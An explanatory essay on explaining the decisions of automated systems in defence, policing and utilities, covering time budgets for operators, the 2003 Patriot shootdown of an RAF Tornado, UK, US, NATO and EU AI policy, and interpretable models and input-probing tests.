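# Explaining the decisions of autonomous systems in defence, policing and utilities, before, during and after the event

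## What it means to ask a machine why it acted

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for what computer systems do. It is particularly important to armed forces, police forces and the companies that run power and water networks, because they use systems that recommend or take actions, sometimes faster than a person can follow. When something goes wrong, a commander, a court or a regulator will want an answer from a human being. For these organisations, an explanation is an account of why a system produced an output or took an action, given to a particular person for a particular purpose.

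Who is asking, and for what purpose, matters more than the definition suggests. In an invented example, a surveillance drone flying a programmed route along a river turns west two kilometres short of its third waypoint. The pilot at the console asks why because she may need to take back the controls and has perhaps ten seconds to do so. Her commander asks because another aircraft of the same type is due out at dusk. Three weeks later, after a neighbouring state complains that the drone crossed its border, an investigator asks too. The investigator has the flight log and a copy of the software, and is under no time pressure.

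The pilot, the commander and the investigator need different explanations. The pilot needs a real-time explanation, one that reaches her while the decision can still change; "storm cell ahead" may be enough. The commander needs an advance explanation, which tells operators before use how a system behaves, what it responds to and where it fails. In this case, it should cover what makes this type of aircraft leave its route and how often it does so for bad reasons. The investigator needs a forensic explanation, which uses records, replay and tests to reconstruct why the system acted after the event. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations of automated business workflows in the same way. Explanations before execution help people validate a system, explanations during it support oversight, and explanations afterwards serve audit and debugging.

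Explaining a decision both quickly and completely is hard. The pilot gets an answer quickly, but it leaves out nearly everything. The investigator can check his own answer by replaying the flight with the storm deleted from the data, but by then the drone has long since crossed the border. An explanation given in advance avoids the time pressure, but it covers the type of aircraft in general and may miss this particular turn. If it does enable the pilot to predict the turn, the pilot has no need to ask about it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the research, counts a user's ability to predict correctly what the system will do as a mark of successful explanation.

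### Advice, veto and completed action

How useful an explanation is also depends on whether anyone can still act on it. Some systems give advice that a person accepts or rejects, some act while a person can veto them, and some finish before a person can respond. Defence, policing and utilities each use all three kinds. The examples below are generic.

| | Military | Police | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
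| Advice | Software proposes a target to an officer | Face-matching software gives a detective a list of possible names | Forecasting software recommends starting a reserve generator |
| Action with a veto | A ship's air defences engage incoming missiles while an operator holds an override | A drone flies itself to an emergency call while a remote pilot can recall it | A program runs a switching sequence to restore supply, which an engineer can halt |
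| Completed action | A vehicle's protection system fires at an incoming rocket | A roadside camera measures a car's speed and photographs its plate | A relay opens a circuit breaker a fraction of a second after a short circuit |

Advice leaves the most room for a real-time explanation, because nothing happens until the person agrees. People do reject advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports on a study that showed 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a military targeting aid. The researchers found strong evidence that participants were averse to its advice, especially when the expected collateral damage was high, despite earlier concerns that soldiers would accept such advice uncritically.

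When the operator has a veto, the action goes ahead unless they stop it, so an explanation has to arrive early enough for them to read it, judge it and reach the override. Time is shortest in military cases. The Department of Defense's earlier directive on autonomous weapons, since superseded, allowed human-supervised systems to select and engage targets (though never human ones) in defence of crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the defence can comfortably handle, so the operator is given a veto in the conditions where they are least able to use it. A system can move from the middle row of the table to the bottom one during a single engagement without anyone changing a setting.

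Real-time explanation is not available for completed action. That leaves advance explanation, which helps people decide whether to switch the system on, and forensic explanation after the event.

Official vocabulary does not follow these lines very closely. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. So an investigator cannot tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether anyone could have stopped the shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* separates supervised weapons, with a human "on the loop", from fully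 autonomous ones, with a human "out of the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the categories and that this can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. The directive's wording may also change soon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September.

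### Why rules leave a readable trace and neural networks do not

The relay and the speed camera act faster than anyone can react, yet they are easy to explain. Speed is therefore a separate problem from opacity, which comes from how the software reaches its output.

Suppose engineers wrote the drone's software as a set of rules. Under one rule, the drone turns for home if its battery is below 30 per cent and home is more than five kilometres away. Under another, it turns towards the clearer side if the weather radar shows a storm cell within three kilometres on its present heading. When the drone turns, the program can log which rule applied and which readings satisfied it. The log makes sense as a reason because a person wrote that reason into the rule. Early artificial intelligence worked much like this. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes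 programs that drew logical inferences and could output a trace of the steps, which became the basis for explanation.

With a neural network nobody writes the rules. A training procedure adjusts a great many numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs on example data come out right. Each unit in the network then does one dull thing. It multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function:

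output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b a constant that training also sets. Feed a camera image of 200 by 200 pixels into a first layer of 1,000 such units, connect every pixel to every unit, and that layer alone has 40 million weights. An engineer can print out every multiplication. In that literal sense a network can show its steps perfectly well. The trouble is that no step corresponds to "storm ahead". Whatever in the network responds to storms is usually spread over many units, and the same units take part in its response to other things.

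Rules are a little less useful for explanation than this suggests. Gunning and Aha concede that the old systems were brittle and that their explanations fell short of what users needed, since a summary of a program's inner workings is not yet an explanation. Miller (2017) develops this point in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. He argues that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is attribution, and that the person looking at it still has to do the explaining. A program with four thousand interacting rules could produce a flawless trace that the pilot could not possibly read in ten seconds.

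An interpretable model is one whose working a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a points score. Engineers can fit these models to data, as they do with black boxes, instead of writing the rules by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high, and that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practice. The usual objection is that interpretable models perform worse. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, a brief on military uses, calls this trade-off the cardinal problem of the field. The trade-off may well hold for camera images. But Gunning and Aha describe their famous graph of it, which puts deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, as "notional", and it is not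 based on measurements. A buyer can test whether a given task needs a black box.

### Fidelity, and two words with double meanings

"Post-hoc" means "after this", but writers disagree about what "this" is. Fettke and colleagues use the term for explanations that come after the process has finished. In machine learning it more often refers to the method. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which extract further information from a model, from an understanding of how the model works. A post-hoc method in this sense explains a trained model from outside, and it can run at any time, including during an event. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a post-hoc method, still at an early stage of development, that explains a network's output in real time by highlighting the parts of a live video feed that matter most to it while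 the operator is watching. An investigator who reads the log of a rule-based relay gets a forensic explanation without using a post-hoc method. It is clearer to use "post-hoc" for the technique and "forensic" for the timing.

"Transparency" has a similar problem. Machine-learning researchers call a model transparent when a person can understand its mechanism. Researchers who study operators use the word for how much of a system's aims, reasoning and expected results the display shows. A display can be very transparent in this second sense while the model behind it is a black box, and its usefulness then depends on whether what it shows is true.

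That last quality is called fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what actually determined the system's output. Post-hoc methods put fidelity at risk because they work from outside the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) observes that these methods aim to show how a model behaved without revealing how it functions, and that a local approximation (a simple stand-in for the model around one case) is accurate for only part of the model. A stand-in fitted to the drone's stormy afternoon might correctly identify distance to the storm as the reason for the turn, but be useless for a clear night with a low battery.

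An account can also be true and still lack fidelity. Miller separates explanation from justification, which shows why a decision was good but does not necessarily describe how the system reached it. "The turn kept the aircraft clear of a storm" justifies the turn even if the network actually made it because of glare on the river. Miller also allows that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a persuasive explanation could in some cases matter more than the true cause. That might be tolerable for a music recommender, but it would serve the drone's pilot badly, because her veto is useful only if she withholds her trust when the system is wrong.

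### Why this and not that

Miller's most useful finding for operators is that people who ask why something happened nearly always have an alternative in mind. Their full question is "Why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what they expected. An answer that ignores the foil can be true but unhelpful. Suppose the pilot asks why the drone turned west and is told "storm cell ahead". If she expected it to carry on along the river, that answers her question. If she wants to know why it turned west instead of landing, it doesn't, because the storm would explain either choice.

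Contrastive questions are also easier to answer, a point Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The explainer needs only what differs between the two cases and can leave out any cause they share, even an unknown one. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of small creatures into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. The six legs are enough to explain why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, but explaining the beetle label without a contrast would also require mentioning the eyes, the wings and the missing sting.

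Contrastive questions suit an operator because her plan supplies the foil. Her question shows which part of the system's behaviour she does not understand, so the answer can be short. But Miller admits that people often ask only "why?" and leave the foil unspoken. A human colleague can usually guess it from tone and context. Software has to ask for it, which takes seconds, or guess, and a wrong guess also wastes time. Miller's evidence comes largely from how people explain things to each other in everyday life, so applying it to someone at a console under pressure is only a reasonable inference.

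The foil depends on who is asking. Miller reports a scheme by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that fits the drone rather well. The pilot is comparing two things the same aircraft might have done. The commander may want to know why this drone turned when the one beside it did not. The investigator may ask why it turned on Tuesday after flying the same route on Monday without trouble. But Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question implies a foil. Some are about a plain fact, and answering them requires an unbroken chain of causes over time. An inquiry will often need that chain, which a contrastive answer cannot replace.

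Contrastive explanation is similar to counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output ("with the storm two kilometres further off, the drone would have flown on"). *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse the two. They are harder to tell apart when the system has only two possible outputs. When it has more, a counterfactual may lead to an outcome the operator never had in mind.

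### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

Research on explaining computer decisions goes back to the 1970s, but much of this vocabulary spread through the explainable AI programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began in May 2017. The programme funded such research and made an existing abbreviation, XAI, widely known. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) set out the questions users should be able to get answered, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" The second is a contrastive question, and the third calls for an explanation in advance.

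Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology. The system builders modified neural networks to learn more explainable features, developed better interpretable models, and inferred approximate models of black boxes by experimenting on them. DARPA set two kinds of test problem. In one, an intelligence analyst received a recommendation with reasons attached and decided whether to pursue it. In the other, an operator sent simulated autonomous vehicles on missions, then received explanations in an after-action review to help decide which tasks to delegate next time. The earlier example of the pilot with ten seconds to spare falls somewhere between these two.

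When the programme ended in 2021, its manager, Turek, listed the findings of its user studies in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them, and helped more when the AI was wrong. The mental effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. The studies had 12,700 participants, but about 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, many presumably online, in conditions quite different from those in a control room or on a ship.

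Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many trained agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and not at all suited to explanation. They also found that their human subjects formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the systems and often kept them.

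## Deciding who needs an explanation, and how much time there is for it

A usable specification for an explainable system lists who will ask why the system acted, what each of them will do with the answer, and how late the answer can arrive and still be useful. A contract that requires only an "explainable" system gives the builder very little guidance. An organisation can and should write the list before it considers any techniques, because the list often rules some out.

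Most lists of who needs an explanation include the same five kinds of people. The table identifies them for a hypothetical missile-defence battery guarding a port, whose software identifies incoming missiles and recommends when to fire.

| Who asks | What they will do with the answer | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fire or hold fire | Seconds before the last effective launch |
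| Commander | Decide whether to allow automatic firing tonight, and in which direction | Before the battery goes on watch |
| Maintainer | Repair the radar, change the software or leave both alone | Before the next watch |
| Investigator | Establish why the battery fired and whether other batteries could do the same | Months for the full account, days for a warning to other crews |
| Affected person | Complain, claim compensation or dispute the official account | The legal deadline for doing so |

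The middle column is the most debatable. If the operator would fire regardless of the reasons on her screen, a real-time explanation is wasted on her, and the money would be better spent on her training. The right-hand column is also open to question, because an investigator has months only if the records last that long. If the battery overwrites its logs after thirty days, someone has to notice the need for an investigation before then.

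Who needs an explanation most urgently varies between organisations. When a police officer stops a man in the street because of a face match, the operator and the affected person both want the reason at once. At a water company, the maintainer may come first, because the priority when a pump shuts itself down is to fix it.

### The time budget

An operator's deadline comes from a subtraction. Start with the warning time, meaning the time between the first detectable sign of an event and the harm, and take away everything the machinery needs:

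time budget = warning time − sensing − computing − carrying out the action

The time budget is the time a person has to read, judge and act, after subtracting the time the equipment needs. Suppose the port battery's radar picks up a missile 40 seconds before impact. The radar needs 9 seconds to build a steady track, and the computer needs 3 to classify the object and prepare an explanation. An interceptor needs 14 seconds to leave its launcher and meet the missile at a safe distance. The time budget is therefore 40 − 9 − 3 − 14 = 14 seconds.

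If an operator has 14 seconds to respond to an alert, and needs 2 to notice it, 5 to decide and 1 to press the button, she has 6 seconds left to read the explanation. Adults read ordinary prose silently at roughly 240 words a minute, or four words a second, so she can read about 24 words.

| Form of explanation | Time to take it in | Fits in 6 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| One line of 12 words | 3 seconds | Yes |
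| A picture with one area highlighted | Perhaps 5 seconds | Just |
| A paragraph of 100 words | 25 seconds | No |

The time allowed for taking in the picture is a guess. An experienced operator might understand a familiar radar plot at a glance but stare at an unfamiliar heat map for half a minute, so the organisation has to time its own people with its own displays. Reading speeds also come from people who were sitting comfortably and under no threat.

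The answer is very sensitive to the numbers. If the missile flies low and the radar gives only 28 seconds of warning, the budget falls to 2 seconds. The battery can still intercept the missile, but the operator barely has time to notice the alert. If four missiles arrive together with the full 40 seconds of warning, she has 3.5 seconds for each. Computing the explanation also uses some of the budget, so a method that takes 4 seconds longer leaves her 2 seconds to read the result. Planning for the shortest credible warning is safer than planning for the average one, because an attacker will choose the short one if he can.

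If the time available is shorter than a person needs to notice, judge and press a button, there is no room for a real-time explanation, however well designed. A person can still make the decision, but has to make it earlier. For example, the commander of an air-defence battery decides beforehand whether it may fire by itself, in which sector, during which hours and at what kinds of object. For that, he needs an advance explanation of what the system tends to mistake for a missile. He can also look for ways to gain time, such as placing a radar further forward or using a first response that someone can undo. An engineer can close a circuit breaker again if it opened for a bad reason, but an interceptor can't be recalled once it has hit an airliner.

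### Fitting the form to the person and the equipment

*Achieving Useful AI Explanations in a High-Tempo Complex Environment* (Braines, Preece and Harborne, 2019) examines how to choose the form of an explanation for a given user and task. Besides the time available, it considers the user's skill, their device, and their access to data and sensors. It also accounts for bandwidth and for which sensors and services are working at that moment. The paper develops a general model of these circumstances and applies it to a series of examples, which cover several kinds of data and both interpretable models and post-hoc methods.

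Bandwidth limits which explanations can arrive in time, and it is easy to overlook at a desk. If a soldier's radio link carries 16 kilobits a second, a highlighted picture of 200 kilobytes takes 100 seconds to arrive, while a line of text takes a small fraction of a second. The picture may be the better explanation in a headquarters but too slow to be any use to the soldier. The right explanation also depends on what data the recipient is allowed to see. An allied officer without clearance for the sensor data can't check a picture made from it, so she may need a statement of how reliable that sensor has been.

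Braines and colleagues treat explanation as a conversation, in which the user comes to understand the system by questioning it. That suits a maintainer or an investigator well. It also helps with the unspoken foil, since the user can say what she had expected. But every exchange takes time, and the operator at the port has time for one line and no follow-up. Their framework is a good checklist for choosing candidate forms of explanation, but trials with operators are needed to find out whether a chosen form improves anyone's decisions.

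### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system, had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so threatens the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry in enough detail to try the method on this case.

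The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, more than four times as long as the invented battery had, and enough to read a short paragraph and think about it. They were relying on a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The summary does not mention any explanation on the display of why the computer had chosen that symbol. The crew sent an electronic challenge to the aircraft's identification equipment, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply, and fired. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's own investigation concluded that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

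The contrastive question for the crew would have been "Why an anti-radiation missile rather than an aircraft coming in to land?" An honest one-line answer would have been that its flight path matched the criteria and it had not replied to IFF. Both facts were also true of a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder descending to its base, which is what the Tornado was. A crew that saw the grounds for the classification would therefore have had a chance to notice how weak those grounds were. It is much less certain that this crew would have taken that chance. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training covered generic threats more than false alarms. The one-line answer would have had perfect fidelity, since the computer did classify the aircraft for those reasons, but the classification was still wrong.

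A line explaining the missing reply might have helped more. The battery's equipment for IFF Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all Coalition aircraft in Iraq used. "No reply" therefore meant only that the battery had received no reply to a Mode 4 challenge, the only kind it could send. "Mode 1 not checked" takes about a second to read and gives a specific reason for doubt. Still, the warning might not have led to a reply. The Board thought that a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's IFF, and it found no firm evidence that the equipment had responded to any challenge during the mission.

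The crew's most promising option was to ask other people whether they were expecting a friendly aircraft there, but the battery was badly placed to do so. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. It listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the unit was working apart from its headquarters. The term does not refer to how much the software did by itself.

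The crew could also have spent some of their minute watching. The Board found that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is the wrong thing to do when the missile is real. A crew can only weigh that risk sensibly if someone has told them beforehand how often the symbol is wrong and what usually causes the error.

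Commanders could have been given an explanation in advance, and it would have been more useful to them than anything on the screen. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. Anyone who knew this could have asked for narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq actually had, which the Board considered necessary. Planners could also have taken the batteries' positions into account when routing returning aircraft. Maintainers lacked information about the aircraft, because some power failures in the IFF may have produced no cockpit warning. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying without IFF, but to use it they would have needed to know that theirs had failed. The crew were the people most affected by the Patriot's decision, yet the battery's owner could easily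 have left them off a list of who needed an explanation.

The investigators had the accident data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. They identified eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and misleading instructions to aircrew. No operator could have absorbed all that in a minute. Caplin (2004), the defence minister, reported the findings to Parliament almost fourteen months after the shooting and stressed that the shooting had no single cause.

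That was too slow to warn other crews. On 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the Tornado was shot down, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a witness from a Patriot command post. He described screens showing ballistic missiles that did not exist or were really friendly aircraft, and a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, who ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The two shootings may have had different causes, and a quick warning after the first might not have saved White. But other crews still needed a provisional account within days, even one with most of the eight factors missing, so the investigator's row in the table has two deadlines.

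### British defence policy

The British armed forces now have to do part of this exercise for every AI project under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The policy applies to all the ministry's staff, at every stage from research to disposal. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

The policy requires staff to identify the groups that interact with an AI system or its development, such as operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces, and to work out how much each group needs to understand. It says only that staff "should" tailor explanations to those groups and set up ways to provide them. However, a more general principle requires that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand systems and their outputs. A team that analysed every group's needs but met only some of them would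 struggle to show that it had complied with that principle, though it could point out that the specific provisions on explanations are advisory. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system in human terms, and it relies on testing to compensate.

The policy is firmer about what people learn beforehand. Teams must define a system's operating limits and communicate them to operators and to whoever owns the risk. They must also have measures to limit its behaviour, for instance by area, time or function. A commander has to make these decisions when the time budget is too small. For systems that give advice, teams should identify other sources of information, which the Patriot crew lacked. The Ministry of Defence describes much of this as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It asks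 teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

### American policy in 2026

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is mainly about control. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The 2023 text also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. These provisions help operators, but they do not oblige anyone to give an operator the reasons for a particular shot while she can still prevent it.

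The Department of Defense also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers the operator-supervised defence of crewed bases and vehicles, where the time available is among the shortest. There are sensible reasons for this, since these defences have been in service for decades and fire at objects rather than people. However, the extra review can miss the cases where the advance decision matters most.

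In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive and a review every year. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check that it is still in force.

The memorandum requires national security agencies to adopt AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not mention explanation. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An operator can sometimes do this without knowing the system's reasons, for example when a drone visibly leaves its route. But the Patriot crew could monitor their screen and still needed a reason to doubt it. The White House also makes commanders accountable for lawful use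 and the protection of civil liberties, which gives them a strong interest in explanations that the memorandum does not oblige anyone to supply.

Targeting doctrine is moving in a related direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the action. After the change, a system that now advises would act unless a human vetoed it, so a late explanation would arrive after the strike instead of delaying it. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

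The Pentagon's older guidance on responsible AI remains, but in a weak form. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects about six tenets the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo, including real-time monitoring. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most of those surveyed had taken at least initial steps, but the office that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous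 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to have a new command for unmanned forces in initial operation by October 2027.

### NATO's principles

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. One of the six, on explainability and traceability, commits the allies to AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, supported by review and validation. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the principle on responsibility as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These are political commitments, and national governments decide what counts as appropriate. The principles do not specify who gets an explanation or how soon, so an ally that gives its operators reasons and one that shows them only a symbol could both claim to follow them.

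### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much more specific, but it does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on use, so if a police force takes over an army's surveillance drone, the Act can apply to the drone's software from then on. Systems that only follow rules written by people generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so a conventional protective relay or speed camera is unlikely to be covered.

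The Act's heaviest duties apply to the systems it lists as "high-risk". These include many police uses, such as remote face recognition and software that assesses the reliability of evidence. They also include safety components, which protect equipment or people, in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that only forecasts next week's demand for water would probably not count as one.

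For these systems the Act deals with most of the people on the list, one way or another:

- The operator gets human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to overreliance, and disregard, override or stop it. The measures have to suit the risk and the context, but the Act sets no number of seconds.
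- The organisation using the system gets instructions. Under Article 13 they must cover its intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, which makes them a legally required form of advance explanation.
- The investigator gets logs. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and both the provider and the user must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
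- The affected person gets a right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which leaves a large gap for utilities. If an AI safety component disconnects a street's electricity, the households affected have no right under the Act to be told why, although the utility must still arrange oversight and keep logs. Article 86 covers police decisions, but other EU or national law can restrict the right, and the courts have their own rules about police evidence. The article also doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal workings. A suspect could learn that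 a face match started the inquiry, and what other evidence counted against him, but not why the software scored his face so highly.

For remote face recognition, Article 14 forbids action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration or border work. The second check takes time and guards against one person's hasty reading. The delay is reasonable when the alternative is to risk arresting the wrong person, but most air-defence crews would not have time for it.

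The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the listed uses, including policing and critical infrastructure, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so in practice few people are likely to be able to use it before December 2027.

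## Explaining a system before it is used

The commander of a port battery has all afternoon to decide whether to let it fire by itself that night, but the operator on watch may have only two seconds to stop it. The commander therefore has to use the afternoon to find out whatever he wants to know about how the software behaves, including how well its makers tested it and whether his crew can predict what it will do.

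### Operating limits and permission to fire

Operating limits are the conditions for which engineers designed and tested a system. Suppose the makers of the battery's software tested it only over open sea, with no more than four objects in the air at once. If six objects appear over land, an operator who knows the limits has reason to doubt the software, even if her screen shows no warning. The Ministry of Defence accepts that AI can make errors even within its operating limits.

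The crew also need to know how good the testing was. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers of software for military decisions record the limitations of their tests and show them to users, particularly if they have tested only in simulation. The record has to be specific to be useful. A commander who reads that the software "labelled 7 of 20 descending aircraft with failed transponders as missiles" knows when to doubt a missile label. He couldn't work that out from "performance may degrade in complex environments".

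He can then build the limits into the permission he gives. The ICRC wants binding rules that restrict autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, keep the weapons away from civilians, and limit the area, duration and number of engagements. The port commander might let the battery fire by itself only out to sea, from ten at night until four in the morning, and no more than four times. Such restrictions also shorten the explanation, because his crew have one fewer failure to remember if he bars the battery from firing by itself into the sector through which friendly aircraft return.

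Engineers can build a limit into the machine. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* on 10 October 2025. The notice covers AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. Among other design choices, it suggests a safety monitor, built by traditional methods, that limits the behaviour of the whole system. On the river drone, a monitor might make the aircraft climb whenever it drops below 150 metres, regardless of what the neural network is doing. People can read the monitor's rules, which they cannot do with the network, so the pilot can learn what the drone will not do. That is often easier to establish than what it will do.

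The Military Aviation Authority also recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training. It expects systems that adjust their own behaviour in service to pose significant certification challenges. Such systems would also be hard to explain in advance, because the model would change after the crew had learned about it. An ordinary software update causes the same problem, so somebody has to check the explanation again after each one.

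### Models that people can read

The simplest way to find out what a system will do is to read it, which requires an interpretable model. A rule list for the battery might look like this, with the software using the first line that fits:

1. If the object answers the friendly-aircraft code, label it friendly.
2. Otherwise, if it is slower than 200 metres a second, label it unknown.
3. Otherwise, if it is descending towards the battery at more than 5 degrees, label it a missile.
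4. Otherwise, label it unknown.

The commander can find a dangerous failure here without running a test. A fast friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, descending towards a runway behind the battery, reaches line 3, which classifies it as a missile. The Patriot crew in Kuwait encountered much the same failure in 2003.

A decision tree works similarly, except that each answer determines the next question. Three yes-or-no questions in a row lead to at most eight outcomes, but ten can lead to 1,024, which is too many for a commander to read in an afternoon.

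Short models can be less accurate because each rule compares one reading with one threshold. If the danger depends on a smooth combination of speed, height and heading, a few rules can only approximate it in steps, and they make mistakes near the edges of those steps. Short models are usually too inaccurate to use on raw camera images, because a single pixel carries little information.

To measure how much accuracy they lose by choosing the readable model, engineers fit both kinds of model to the same data and compare them on new cases. Suppose the network mislabels 60 of 2,000 new radar tracks and the rule list mislabels 90, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If 50 of the rule list's errors involve aircraft with silent transponders in the northern sector, the commander can forbid automatic firing there. That leaves 40 errors elsewhere, though the operator must now handle the northern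 sector herself. He could restrict the network in the same way only if its errors also clustered, which his engineers would have to discover by testing.

### Changing one input at a time

Engineers can probe a model even when nobody can interpret its inner workings. They take a recorded case, change only one input and check whether the output changes.

Suppose testers start with an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, descending at 3 degrees and not answering the friendly code. The software labels it an aircraft. The testers steepen the descent one degree at a time, and at 8 degrees the label changes to missile. The crew can then remember that, at this speed, the software labels an aircraft that doesn't answer the code as a missile if it is descending at 8 degrees or more. Because only the angle changed, the test is also good evidence that the angle caused the change in label.

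Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of inputs that work together. At 350 metres a second, the label might change at a descent of only 4 degrees. Engineers who varied only the speed, with the descent fixed at 3 degrees, would conclude that speed made no difference. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. With six inputs and ten values for each, changing one at a time from a single starting case takes 55 runs, while covering all combinations takes a million. Real systems have far more than six inputs, and the Military Aviation Authority regards testing in all foreseeable operating conditions as infeasible. The choice of starting cases therefore matters a great deal. Good candidates include past accidents, near misses and any situation an enemy could arrange.

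### Summaries of learned behaviour

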